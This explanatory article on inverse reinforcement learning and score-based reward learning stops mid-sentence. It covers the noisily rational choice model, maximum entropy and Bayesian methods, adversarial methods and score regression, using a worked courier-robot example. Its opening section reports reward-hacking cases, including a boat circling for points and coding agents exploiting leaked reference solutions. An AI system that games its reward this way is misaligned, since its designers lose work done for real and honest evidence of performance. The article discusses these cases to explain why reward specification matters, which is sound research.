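# Inferring goals from demonstrations, ratings and dialogue: inverse reinforcement learning and learning from language

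## The problem: working out what someone wants from what they do and say

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a goal from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. An engineer supplies the rule that produces those numbers, called the reward function. In IRL, the learner is given the behaviour and has to find the reward function. Researchers have since also used other evidence, including people's ratings of what a machine did, their descriptions of what they want, and their answers to the machine's questions.

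The main reason to infer a reward function is that people are bad at writing one. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many researchers never face this difficulty because they work on benchmarks with predefined reward functions. Anyone with a new task does face it, and the true measure of success is often only a 1 or 0 at the end, which gives a learning program very little to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) described the usual practice, in which experts search by hand, through ad hoc trial and error, for a substitute that gives rewards more often.

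If the substitute doesn't match what the designers want, even successful optimisation can produce the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made famous a case from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and, to help it along, rewarded it for hitting green blocks on the course. DeepMind (2020) explained that this extra reward changed the optimal behaviour, so that the boat earned most by going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Similarly, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), rewarding a traffic control system for the average speed of vehicles could lead cars to block motorway on-ramps, because cars that never join the motorway cannot slow its traffic.

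Recent systems have the same problem. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes the training of software agents, reports that in one coding environment during an early run, 42.84% of the trajectories that earned any reward had exploited reference solutions the agents could access. The developers removed the leaks they found. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such incidents, advises designers to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing.

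Part of the difficulty is that a single reward number has to combine several aims. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a car merging onto a motorway. A designer might give +1 for any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the neighbouring traffic and −1 for any that does the opposite. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each addition needs a weight that somebody has to guess. Most drivers could not state those weights, but they apply something like them every day, so it might be possible to infer the weights from how they drive.

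### The forward problem and the inverse one

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, and its vocabulary is small. Take a delivery robot.

- A **state** is a description of the situation at one moment: where the robot is, what it carries, what time it is.
- An **action** is what it does next.
- The **dynamics** are the rule for how the environment moves from one state to the next after an action, usually with probabilities, since a path may turn out to be blocked.
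- A **policy** is a rule that gives the action to take, or a probability for each action, in every state.
- A **trajectory** is one recorded run of behaviour, as a sequence of states and actions.
- A **reward function** gives a number to each situation or action, higher meaning more wanted.

Rewards arrive over time, and the **discount factor** γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones count. If the rewards along a trajectory are $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on, their discounted sum, called the return, is

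$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the sum. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) requires γ to be below 1 or the run to have a last step, because otherwise the sum could grow without limit.

Many methods also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of **features**, measured properties such as minutes taken or metres of flower bed crossed. They then need to estimate only a few weights, rather than a number for every possible situation. However, the inferred reward cannot include a concern that has no feature of its own.

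The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return, given a reward function and the dynamics. The inverse problem, as Arora and Doshi define it, is to find the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories, given the same dynamics. The person or system that produced the trajectories is the **demonstrator**. Much of the literature uses "expert" instead, regardless of the demonstrator's skill.

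A simpler use of the same recordings is to copy them. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, without inferring a goal. This is often good enough, and it avoids a good deal of computation. But Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* that a copied policy contains no account of why an action was desirable, so it may give no reliable guidance when circumstances differ from those in the recordings. If the council closes a bridge, a copied rule such as "turn left at the bridge" becomes useless, while a reward such as "minutes are bad and trampled flowers are worse" still applies. This advantage depends on the learner finding the right reward, and several different rewards may explain the same recordings equally well.

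### Where the idea came from

Engineers had worked on a version of this problem decades before Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed it for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) begin the history with Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control. One motive for Russell's version was to model the behaviour of people and animals, whose reward functions can't be observed but might be inferred. Arora and Doshi also credit Russell with the argument that a reward function carries over to new conditions better than a policy does, because even a slight change in the dynamics can ruin a policy.

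Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described the complete set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set is awkwardly large, and even includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. They then gave three methods for choosing one reward function from the set. Two need the demonstrator's entire policy, while the third needs only a finite number of recorded trajectories, which are usually the only data available.

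*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gets around this with an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, judged by the demonstrator's unknown reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward. The paper's standard example is driving, where people struggle to say how they trade one consideration against another. The approach works very well for apprenticeship in a fixed environment, but less well for someone who wants to use the inferred reward elsewhere, because the guarantee applies to the policy. Arora and Doshi describe applications that followed, including a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from a reward over 24 features, inferred from a human pilot's flights, and early systems that predicted taxi routes.

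### What a person can offer as evidence

Most early work used demonstrations, but these can be hard to collect. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that expert demonstrations take time and money. Some algorithms also need bad or random runs, which they say people find hard to produce on request. They instead have someone rate finished runs, which may come from the logs of a system already in use. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, observe that the rater need not be able to do the task, just as a food critic can judge a dish without being able to cook it. Demonstrations can also be easy to collect when people would be doing the task anyway. Gleave and Toyer mention car makers that learn from their customers' driving.

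| Evidence | What the person does | What it costs them | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Performs the task | Time, and enough skill to do it well; almost nothing if they do the task anyway | The trade-offs they make in the situations they meet |
| Scores | Gives each finished run one number | Watching the run and keeping to a steady scale | How much better one run is than another, including bad runs nobody would demonstrate |
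| Instructions | States an aim or a limit | A sentence or two | Wishes that no demonstration happened to touch, though seldom their exact weight |
| Dialogue | Answers questions over several turns | Repeated attention and thought | The particular points on which the learner is unsure, if it asks about them |

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a learner can treat nearly all evidence of what someone wants, whether actions or words, as a choice from a set of options. Someone who demonstrates a route has chosen it over every other route they could have taken. Someone who says "Do not go over the water" has chosen that sentence over others, and the learner connects it to rewards by working out which trajectories fit it. But the learner often cannot see the set of options. A user who never takes the canal path may dislike it or may not know it is there,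 and the two explanations lead to different rewards.

Two lines of research use the word "score" for unrelated things. El Asri and colleagues use it for a mark that a person gives to a whole trajectory. In statistics, the score of a probability density is the gradient of its logarithm, and *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) built "score-based" generative modelling on that definition. For a distribution over a robot's possible movements, this gradient is an arrow at each movement, pointing towards nearby movements that the demonstrator makes more often. A program estimates it from data. Both kinds of score now appear in inverse reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues extract a reward from the statistical kind, as does *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), and neither method uses human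 ratings. From here on, **score** means a person's rating of a whole trajectory, and **density gradient** means the statistical quantity.

### From choices to rewards: the noisily rational model

A choice becomes evidence about a reward only once the learner assumes something about how people choose. The simplest assumption is that they always take the best option. It is brittle, since one careless choice is then enough to rule out the person's true reward. Most of the field uses a softer assumption, the **noisily rational model**, also called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of picking an option proportional to the exponential of its reward. For an option $c$ from a set $C$,

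$$P(c) = \frac{\exp\big(r(c)/T\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(r(c')/T\big)}$$

where $r(c)$ is the option's reward and $T$ is the **temperature**, a positive number that sets how random the choices are. As $T$ approaches zero the person nearly always picks the best option, and at a very high temperature they pick almost blindly. Jeon and colleagues write the same formula with a coefficient β, which is 1 divided by the temperature, so a high β means a more rational person.

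The formula is convenient, and there is also an argument for it. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for an average reward within some fixed distance of the best. Of all the ways of choosing that fit this description, the noisily rational one has the highest entropy, which means it requires the fewest further assumptions.

The formula makes one option more probable than another by a factor of exp(difference in reward/$T$), so mistakes that lose little reward are common and mistakes that lose a lot are rare. This seems about right for slips, but it fits badly when errors consistently go in one direction, as with a person who always underestimates how long a walk will take.

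### A courier, three routes and a flower bed

A small example makes the arithmetic easy to check. A courier robot carries parcels from a shop to a customer, and its user can steer it along any of three routes. Route A takes 10 minutes and stays on the pavement. Route B takes 7 minutes and crosses 2 metres of flower bed. Route C takes 5 minutes and crosses 6 metres. Each delivery is a single decision, so discounting plays no part. The reward is

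$$r = -(a \times \text{minutes} + b \times \text{metres})$$

with weights $a$ and $b$ that differ from user to user. A careful user has $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.5. A hurried one has $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 0.1.

For the careful user, route A has a reward of −(0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = −2.0, route B has −(1.4 + 1.0) = −2.4, and route C has −(1.0 + 3.0) = −4.0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these rewards are 0.1353, 0.0907 and 0.0183, which sum to 0.2443. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the probability of each route.

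| Route | Minutes | Metres of flower bed | Careful user: reward | Careful user: probability | Hurried user: reward | Hurried user: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −2.0 | 0.554 | −5.0 | 0.088 |
| B | 7 | 2 | −2.4 | 0.371 | −3.7 | 0.323 |
| C | 5 | 6 | −4.0 | 0.075 | −3.1 | 0.589 |

The careful user takes the second-best route more than a third of the time, because it is only 0.4 worse, and takes C about once in thirteen deliveries. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of A to 0.681. At a temperature of 10, the three probabilities would be 0.360, 0.346 and 0.295, and a learner would need to observe a great many deliveries to detect any preference.

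Now suppose the learner knows the three probabilities and the temperature but has to work backwards to the weights. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of A and B is 0.4, which by the reward formula must equal 2$b$ − 3$a$. For A and C, the logarithm is 2.0, which must equal 6$b$ − 5$a$. The only solution is $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.5, the careful user's weights. Real learners face a much harder problem because they have a few dozen choices instead of exact probabilities, and they don't know for certain what the temperature is or even which features count.

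Now the courier moves to a new neighbourhood with two routes. Route D takes 12 minutes and crosses no flower bed, and route E takes 6 minutes and crosses 3 metres. A copied policy can't choose between them because it consists of probabilities for A, B and C, but the weights still apply. For the careful user, D is worth −2.4 and E is worth −2.7, so the model gives D a probability of 0.574. For the hurried user, D is worth −6.0 and E is worth −3.3, so the model gives E a probability above 0.9. Because the careful user's margin is small, an estimate of $b$ that was a third too low would send the courier through the flowers in the new neighbourhood, even though it would still rank A first in the old one.

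## Fitting a reward to demonstrations

Fitting a reward to recorded behaviour takes four steps. The designer chooses a form for the reward, such as a weighted sum of features or a neural network, and then a model of how the demonstrator chooses, usually the noisily rational one. A program adjusts the reward until the modelled behaviour resembles the recordings, and then solves the forward problem to get a policy. In most algorithms the last two steps run in a loop, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as two coupled updates, typically one to the reward and one to the policy.

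The third step is the hard one, because many rewards explain the same recordings. The main fitting rules differ in how they choose among these rewards.

### Matching feature averages

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can imitate a demonstrator without recovering the right reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return depends only on its average feature totals, so any policy with the same averages as the demonstrator earns the same expected return, whatever the weights are. For the careful user in the courier example, these averages are 8.51 minutes and 1.19 metres of flower bed per delivery. The algorithm finds a policy that matches them.

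1. Start with any policy, put it on a list and compute its feature averages.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin. The weights have a maximum length, since otherwise doubling them would double the margin.
3. If the margin is below a tolerance ε, stop. Otherwise compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

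At the end, a random mixture of the listed policies performs within ε of the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng also proved how many recordings are enough. With $k$ features and a chance δ of failure, the number is

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 175,000 trajectories. It is a worst-case figure, and it grows steeply as γ approaches 1.

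In the courier example, the algorithm copies the user perfectly but learns nothing about what they want. Once all three routes are on the list, no weights give the user's averages a higher score than every route, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The largest possible margin is then zero, and only zero weights achieve it. The algorithm returns a mixture that takes route A 55.4% of the time, B 37.1% and C 7.5%.

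In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) raised a related problem with Maximum Margin Planning, a 2006 method that also looks for a reward under which the demonstrator clearly does better than any alternative. The method struggles when no such reward exists, which is often the case because people are imperfect. They also pointed out that many mixtures of policies can have the same feature averages, and that Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing between them.

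### Maximum entropy

Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated averages, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. This distribution makes some trajectories more likely than others only as far as matching the averages requires.

Write $f(\tau)$ for the feature totals of a trajectory τ, and $\tilde f$ for their average over the demonstrations. The task is to maximise $-\sum P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$ while keeping $\sum P(\tau) f(\tau) = \tilde f$ and $\sum P(\tau) = 1$. The standard technique gives each constraint a multiplier, here θ for the features and λ for the total, and sets the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero:

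$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for the probability gives

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau'))$$

This is the noisily rational model at temperature 1, with whole trajectories as the options. The multipliers θ have turned into the reward weights.

To find θ, the program maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations, which is $L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$. The derivative of $\log Z$ is the model's own feature average, so the gradient is

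$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, f(\tau)$$

The gradient of $L$ is the demonstrated feature averages minus the model's. Each step raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator accumulates more of than the model does, and the steps stop when the averages match. If the dynamics are deterministic, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum of $L$ that is lower than the global one.

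For the courier, θ is (−$a$, −$b$). With both weights at zero, the model takes each route a third of the time and averages 7.33 minutes and 2.67 metres of flower bed. The careful user is 1.18 minutes slower and crosses 1.47 fewer metres. The first step therefore makes $b$ positive, which penalises crossing flower beds, but it also makes $a$ negative, which rewards extra minutes, because the slowest route crosses the least flower bed. Later steps turn $a$ positive only as $b$ grows.

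With three routes, solving for the weights directly is quicker, as with the exact probabilities earlier. If the careful user takes A 554 times, B 371 times and C 75 times in 1,000 deliveries, the log odds are 0.4 for A over B and 1.6 for B over C, which again give $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.5.

The estimates are much less reliable with small samples. Over 20 deliveries, the same user could easily take A 11 times, B 6 times and C 3 times. The same calculation then gives $a$ = −0.13 and $b$ = 0.11, which would mean the user enjoys delay.

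### Keeping several rewards in play

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability for every candidate reward instead of choosing one. The learner starts with a prior, its probabilities before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies each by how likely that reward makes the observed actions:

$$P(r \mid \text{data}) \propto P(r) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, r)$$

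The result is the **posterior**. If the courier's prior gives equal probability to a careful user and a hurried one, a single delivery by route A raises the probability of "careful" to 0.554/(0.554 + 0.088), or 86%. The 20 deliveries that gave a negative $a$ above favour "careful" by nearly three million to one. That confidence comes partly from the prior, which allows no third kind of user, and no amount of data can correct a prior that gives the true reward zero probability.

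Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that most earlier algorithms fit into this framework. Their method returns only the most probable reward, which takes less computation than finding the whole posterior but does not show what remains uncertain.

The 2007 method gives each action a probability according to the best return available after it. Ziebart and colleagues objected to this choice model. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a customer, and two of them start on the same street. A model that assigns probabilities street by street gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, while one that assigns them to whole trajectories gives each route a third.

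They compared the models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The reward used 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They fitted it on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the remaining 7,403.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
|---|---|---|
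| Fastest route, nothing inferred | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Street by street | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did best on both measures, though only slightly better than the street-by-street model. The test concerned only that model of how people choose, so it provides little evidence about the value of keeping a posterior.

### When the environment is random

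The 2008 derivation can infer the wrong reward when actions have random outcomes. Suppose the careful user can take a pavement route that always lasts 10 minutes, or a route over a swing bridge that lasts 5 or 15 minutes with equal probability. Neither crosses a flower bed. The average reward is −2.0 either way, so a noisily rational user should take each route half the time. But Ziebart and colleagues' approximation for random environments weights an action by the average of the *exponentiated* rewards of its possible outcomes. That weight is exp(−2) = 0.135 for the pavement and (exp(−1) + exp(−3))/2 = 0.209 for the bridge, so the model predicts that the user will take the bridge 61% of the time. If the user takes both routes equally often, the only weight on minutes that fits is zero, and the learner concludes that the user doesn't care about time.

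Gleave and Toyer trace this bias to the definition of entropy. The entropy of a trajectory is the sum of two parts, one from the demonstrator's choices and one from the environment's randomness. Maximising the sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Ziebart's 2010 correction maximises only the first part, the causal entropy. "Causal" means, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) defines it, that each action may depend on past states but not on future ones. The solution is a pair of equations:

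$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there, $V(s)$ is the value of the state, and $s'$ is the next state. The probability of an action is $\exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$. Because the average over outcomes now comes before the exponential, the bridge and the pavement each have a probability of 50%.

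### The cost of planning, and the adversarial shortcut

Each gradient step uses the model's feature averages, which depend on how the model behaves under the current weights, so the program has to solve a planning problem each time it adjusts the reward. In the courier example, this means computing three exponentials. A city has far too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues used two passes over the road network, one backwards from the destination to get the probability of each turn and one forwards to count how often the model visits each street. Their network had over 300,000 road segments, and they still restricted the model to reasonably good paths to save time. Bajgar, Abate and Gatsis (2024) explain in *Walking The Values In Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that basic Bayesian methods have the same problem, because they must plan afresh at every step of their search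 through possible rewards. For a walking robot, whose joints can take any angle, solving each planning problem takes a complete reinforcement learning run.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids both the list of trajectories and the repeated full runs. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's states and actions from those of the current policy. The policy then trains for a few steps, with the discriminator's output as its reward, to make its behaviour more like the demonstrator's. Then the discriminator trains again on the new behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is a precedent for this idea. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets their margin step as a classifier that the next policy is trained to fool.

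Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from 2018, follows the same procedure but builds the discriminator around a reward function, partly in the hope that the reward will survive a change of dynamics:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp r(s,a)}{\exp r(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of the action. When the policy imitates perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, so $D$ is ½ everywhere. The formula then makes $r$ equal to $\log \pi$, the logarithm of the policy itself, so a perfect imitation doesn't guarantee a reward that means anything outside the policy.

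The shortcut also makes training unstable. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues explain in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the discriminator compares the demonstrator only with the latest policy, so its output is a local correction that goes out of date as the policy changes. Training also tends to fail if the discriminator becomes too accurate.

### Fitting without an adversary

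Researchers have recently tried to remove the contest from these methods while keeping the computation low. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) return to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations and penalise large changes to the reward. They prove that no update can lower the likelihood if the penalty is strong enough and the program finds the exact best policy after each update. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, only approximates that policy, and it uses a weaker penalty because the one in the proof makes learning too slow.

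PIRO was tested on simulated walking bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with one demonstration per task. On the four-legged Ant, PIRO got a return of 5,967, compared with the demonstrator's 5,926, while GAIL and AIRL both got less than 1,000. On the one-legged Hopper, GAIL did slightly better than PIRO. PIRO led in four harder tests of maze navigation and hand control, but in two of them its return was well under half the demonstrator's. PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

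Diwan and colleagues instead limit how far the policy can change in each update. Their algorithm, TRIRL, takes a large step in the reward, then improves the policy only within that limit, called a trust region. The resulting policy is not yet optimal for the new reward. But they proved that it is exactly optimal for a reward that moved a shorter distance in the same direction, so the algorithm shortens the reward step to match. Each round therefore produces a reward and its best policy using a local search. Across eight simulated tasks, TRIRL outperformed earlier imitation methods by a factor of 2.4 on an aggregate measure. The guarantee weakens in practice because a neural network has to estimate how the demonstrator's behaviour differs from the policy's.

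A third approach removes the loop. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) starts from the fact that $\log \pi$, used as a reward, always explains the behaviour. For the careful user's three routes, these logarithms are −0.591, −0.991 and −2.591. Each is 1.409 above the true reward, so a learner given the true reward of one route can work out this difference and subtract it to recover the other two.

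When actions have later consequences, the necessary shift varies from state to state. Their method, GenPQR, first trains an ordinary classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions, then uses repeated regression to work out the long-run value of a fixed reference policy, which determines the shifts. This is much easier than searching for the best policy. The designer has to supply a normalisation, such as the reward of doing nothing, and if that is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong too. Arora and Doshi describe earlier methods that also treated the problem as classification but assumed the reward was linear in known features.

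In simulations, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, a 2020 method that relies on one reference action. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. GenPQR's main weakness is that it struggles with demonstrators who hardly ever vary their choices. The actions they rarely choose have probabilities close to zero, where a tiny error in the estimate changes the logarithm enormously.

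### Weights, networks and programs

The form of the reward limits what any fitting rule can find. Linear weights are easy to read, and a person can see that $a$ = −0.13 is absurd, but somebody has to think of the features. A neural network can work from raw measurements, and the maximum-entropy gradient still applies, with the derivatives of the reward replacing the features. But a person can learn very little about what the system will pursue from thousands of network parameters.

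Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, use a third form, a short Python program. A language model reads demonstrations and writes several candidate programs that each assign a reward to a state. The system scores the programs with AIRL's classification measure, which is high when demonstrated states get high rewards and other states get low ones. It then shows the language model the states that a program got wrong and asks for a revision. It keeps the best programs and repeats the process. It can also train a policy on the best program and add the resulting runs as new counterexamples.

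On MuJoCo, Sapora and colleagues compared the average returns of policies trained on each reward. The first column shows training on the true reward.

| Task | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
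| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE was weaker on Humanoid, which has by far the most measurements per state. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model loses track of long lists of numbers. The search called the language model about 2,000 times per task. GAIL's improvement with more data suggests that its poor results in Chen and colleagues' tests came partly from having a single demonstration, although the two groups used different simulators.

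In BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as opening a door, GRACE learned from 8 demonstrations per task and GAIL from 2,000. On a task with two doors, policies trained on GRACE's reward always succeeded, while GAIL's succeeded 37% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors GRACE, because its programs read the grid directly, while GAIL's network had to interpret images.

The third test used three Clock app tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. Sapora and colleagues report accurate rewards from 8 to 12 demonstrations per task, but give only averaged learning curves for the trained agents. Their counterexamples came from other apps, so a program could reject many of them just by checking for the Clock app.

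### Signs of a bad fit

A mismatch in the feature averages after fitting is an obvious warning sign. A match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a flexible enough reward can match anything. In the courier example, two weights can reproduce almost any pair of log odds, so the fit would look perfect even if the user were avoiding a dog on route B. A fourth route would test the weights. If it takes 8 minutes and crosses 1 metre, the careful user's weights predict about 90 trips along it for every 100 along A. If the user makes only 20, either the reward lacks a feature or the model of choice is wrong. For the same reason, it helps to keep some recordings out of the fitting and check whether the reward predicts them better than a simple rule does. Ziebart and colleagues did this, using the fastest route as the simple rule.

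Unstable weights are another warning. If moving one or two deliveries from B to C changes the sign of $a$, there is too little data. Weights that keep growing usually mean that the demonstrator always made the same choice. If the user took route A 20 times out of 20, the likelihood would keep rising as $b$ went to infinity.

A reward that classifies states accurately can also be a poor signal for training policies. GRACE's programs reached perfect accuracy on BabyAI states not used in the search. Yet on a new task with matching doors, policies trained on the inferred reward succeeded 35% of the time, against 79% with the true reward. Sapora and colleagues found that some correct programs gave a learning agent too little guidance during a task. Asking the language model to make the reward rise steadily over a demonstration fixed several of these failures.

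Diwan and colleagues used a stricter test. They froze the inferred reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The results below are scaled so that 1 is the demonstrator's level.

| Task | TRIRL: original policy | TRIRL: new policy | AIRL: original policy | AIRL: new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
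| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

On Hopper, AIRL produced the better policy during fitting, but its reward was almost useless for training a new learner. Judging the rewards only by the original policies would have meant choosing the wrong one.

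## Fitting a reward to scored behaviour: score-based IRL

Every fitting rule so far treats the recorded behaviour as an example to follow, so bad runs distort the inferred reward. Score-based inverse reinforcement learning (SBIRL) can learn from runs of any quality, even random ones, because a person has scored each run. El Asri and colleagues treat each score as a noisy measurement of the run's return, so finding the reward becomes a regression problem.

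### Regressing scores on features

SBIRL assumes that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its $d$ features, $r(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s)$. It has three steps.

1. Add up the features of each scored run $h$, with the usual discount: $\mu(h) = \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)$. The run's return is then $\theta \cdot \mu(h)$.
2. Find the weights whose predicted returns come closest to the scores $v_1, \dots, v_n$:

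$$\theta_n = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(v_i - \theta \cdot \mu(h_i)\big)^2$$

3. Train a policy on the reward $\theta_n \cdot \phi(s)$ with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The second step has an exact solution, so unlike maximum-entropy fitting, SBIRL has to solve only one planning problem, at the end.

Giving the score as a reward at the last step would be simpler, but it doesn't work. Discounting would count the length of a run twice, because the rater has usually taken it into account already. With γ = 0.9, a score of 8 that arrives after 5 steps is worth 4.7 at the start of the run, and one that arrives after 20 steps is worth 1.0, although the rater liked both runs equally. A reward that depends only on the state also can't distinguish runs that end in the same place. All the courier's deliveries end at the customer's door, so they would all get the same final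 reward.

### Three scores for the courier

Suppose the careful user scores deliveries out of ten. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so the fit needs a constant feature, equal to 1 for every delivery, with its own weight $c$. (In a task with many steps, the constant should enter only once per run, since a constant paid at every step would reward dawdling.) If the user gives route A 8.0, B 7.6 and C 6.0, the weights must satisfy

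$$c - 10a = 8.0, \qquad c - 7a - 2b = 7.6, \qquad c - 5a - 6b = 6.0$$

The solution is $c$ = 10, $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.5, which are the user's true weights.

Most people would give whole-number scores. Fitting the same scores rounded to 8, 8 and 6 gives $c$ = 13, $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 0.75. In the new neighbourhood, route D is then worth −6.0 and route E −5.25, so the courier takes E, through the flowers. Under the true weights D is better, at −2.4 against −2.7 for E, so a change of 0.4 in one score has reversed the decision.

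The fit doesn't reveal this, because three weights can match almost any three scores exactly. With more runs than features, some error is left over, which shows how far the scores are from the model, and individual mistakes start to average out. But scoring the same three routes again won't help if the user rounds 7.6 to 8 every time. A less consistent rater is more useful here. If the user's impression varies by about a point from day to day before rounding, route B gets some 7s and 9s as well as 8s, and its average settles at 7.6. Even then, a 95% chance of ranking D above E takes about 400 ratings of each of the three routes, compared with about 65 of each if the user scores trial runs on D and E themselves.

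### How far off the reward can be

El Asri and colleagues proved two bounds that generalise these points. They assume that some set of weights θ* gives every run a return equal to its score, apart from an error that averages zero. They also assume that the runs are independent, that very large errors are rare (as on any scale with a minimum and maximum), and that the feature sums are bounded.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet. A rater who always rounds scores in the same direction violates it, as does one who doesn't discount the way the learner does. At γ = 0.9, the first 22 steps of a long run carry 90% of the weight, but someone who has just watched the whole run may well remember the end best.

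Under these assumptions, with enough runs and with probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error of the inferred reward satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(r_{\theta^*}(S) - r_{\theta_n}(S))^2\big] \le \frac{\lambda_M}{\lambda_m} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2\big(d + 2\sqrt{d \ln(9/\delta)} + 2\ln(9/\delta)\big)}{n} + o(1/n)$$

Here σ is the size of the noise, ν is the distribution of states over which the error is averaged, and the last term vanishes faster than the rest. The error falls roughly as $d/n$, so twice as many features need twice as many runs for the same error. The two λ terms describe coverage. $\lambda_m$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[\mu(H)\mu(H)^\top]$, which is small when some combination of features barely varies across the runs. $\lambda_M$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}_\nu[\phi(S)\phi(S)^\top]$, which is large when the features take large values in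 states that are likely under ν.

The second bound concerns the policy trained on the inferred reward, here $\hat\pi$. It limits the squared gap between the best possible true return and the true return of $\hat\pi$, averaged over starting states:

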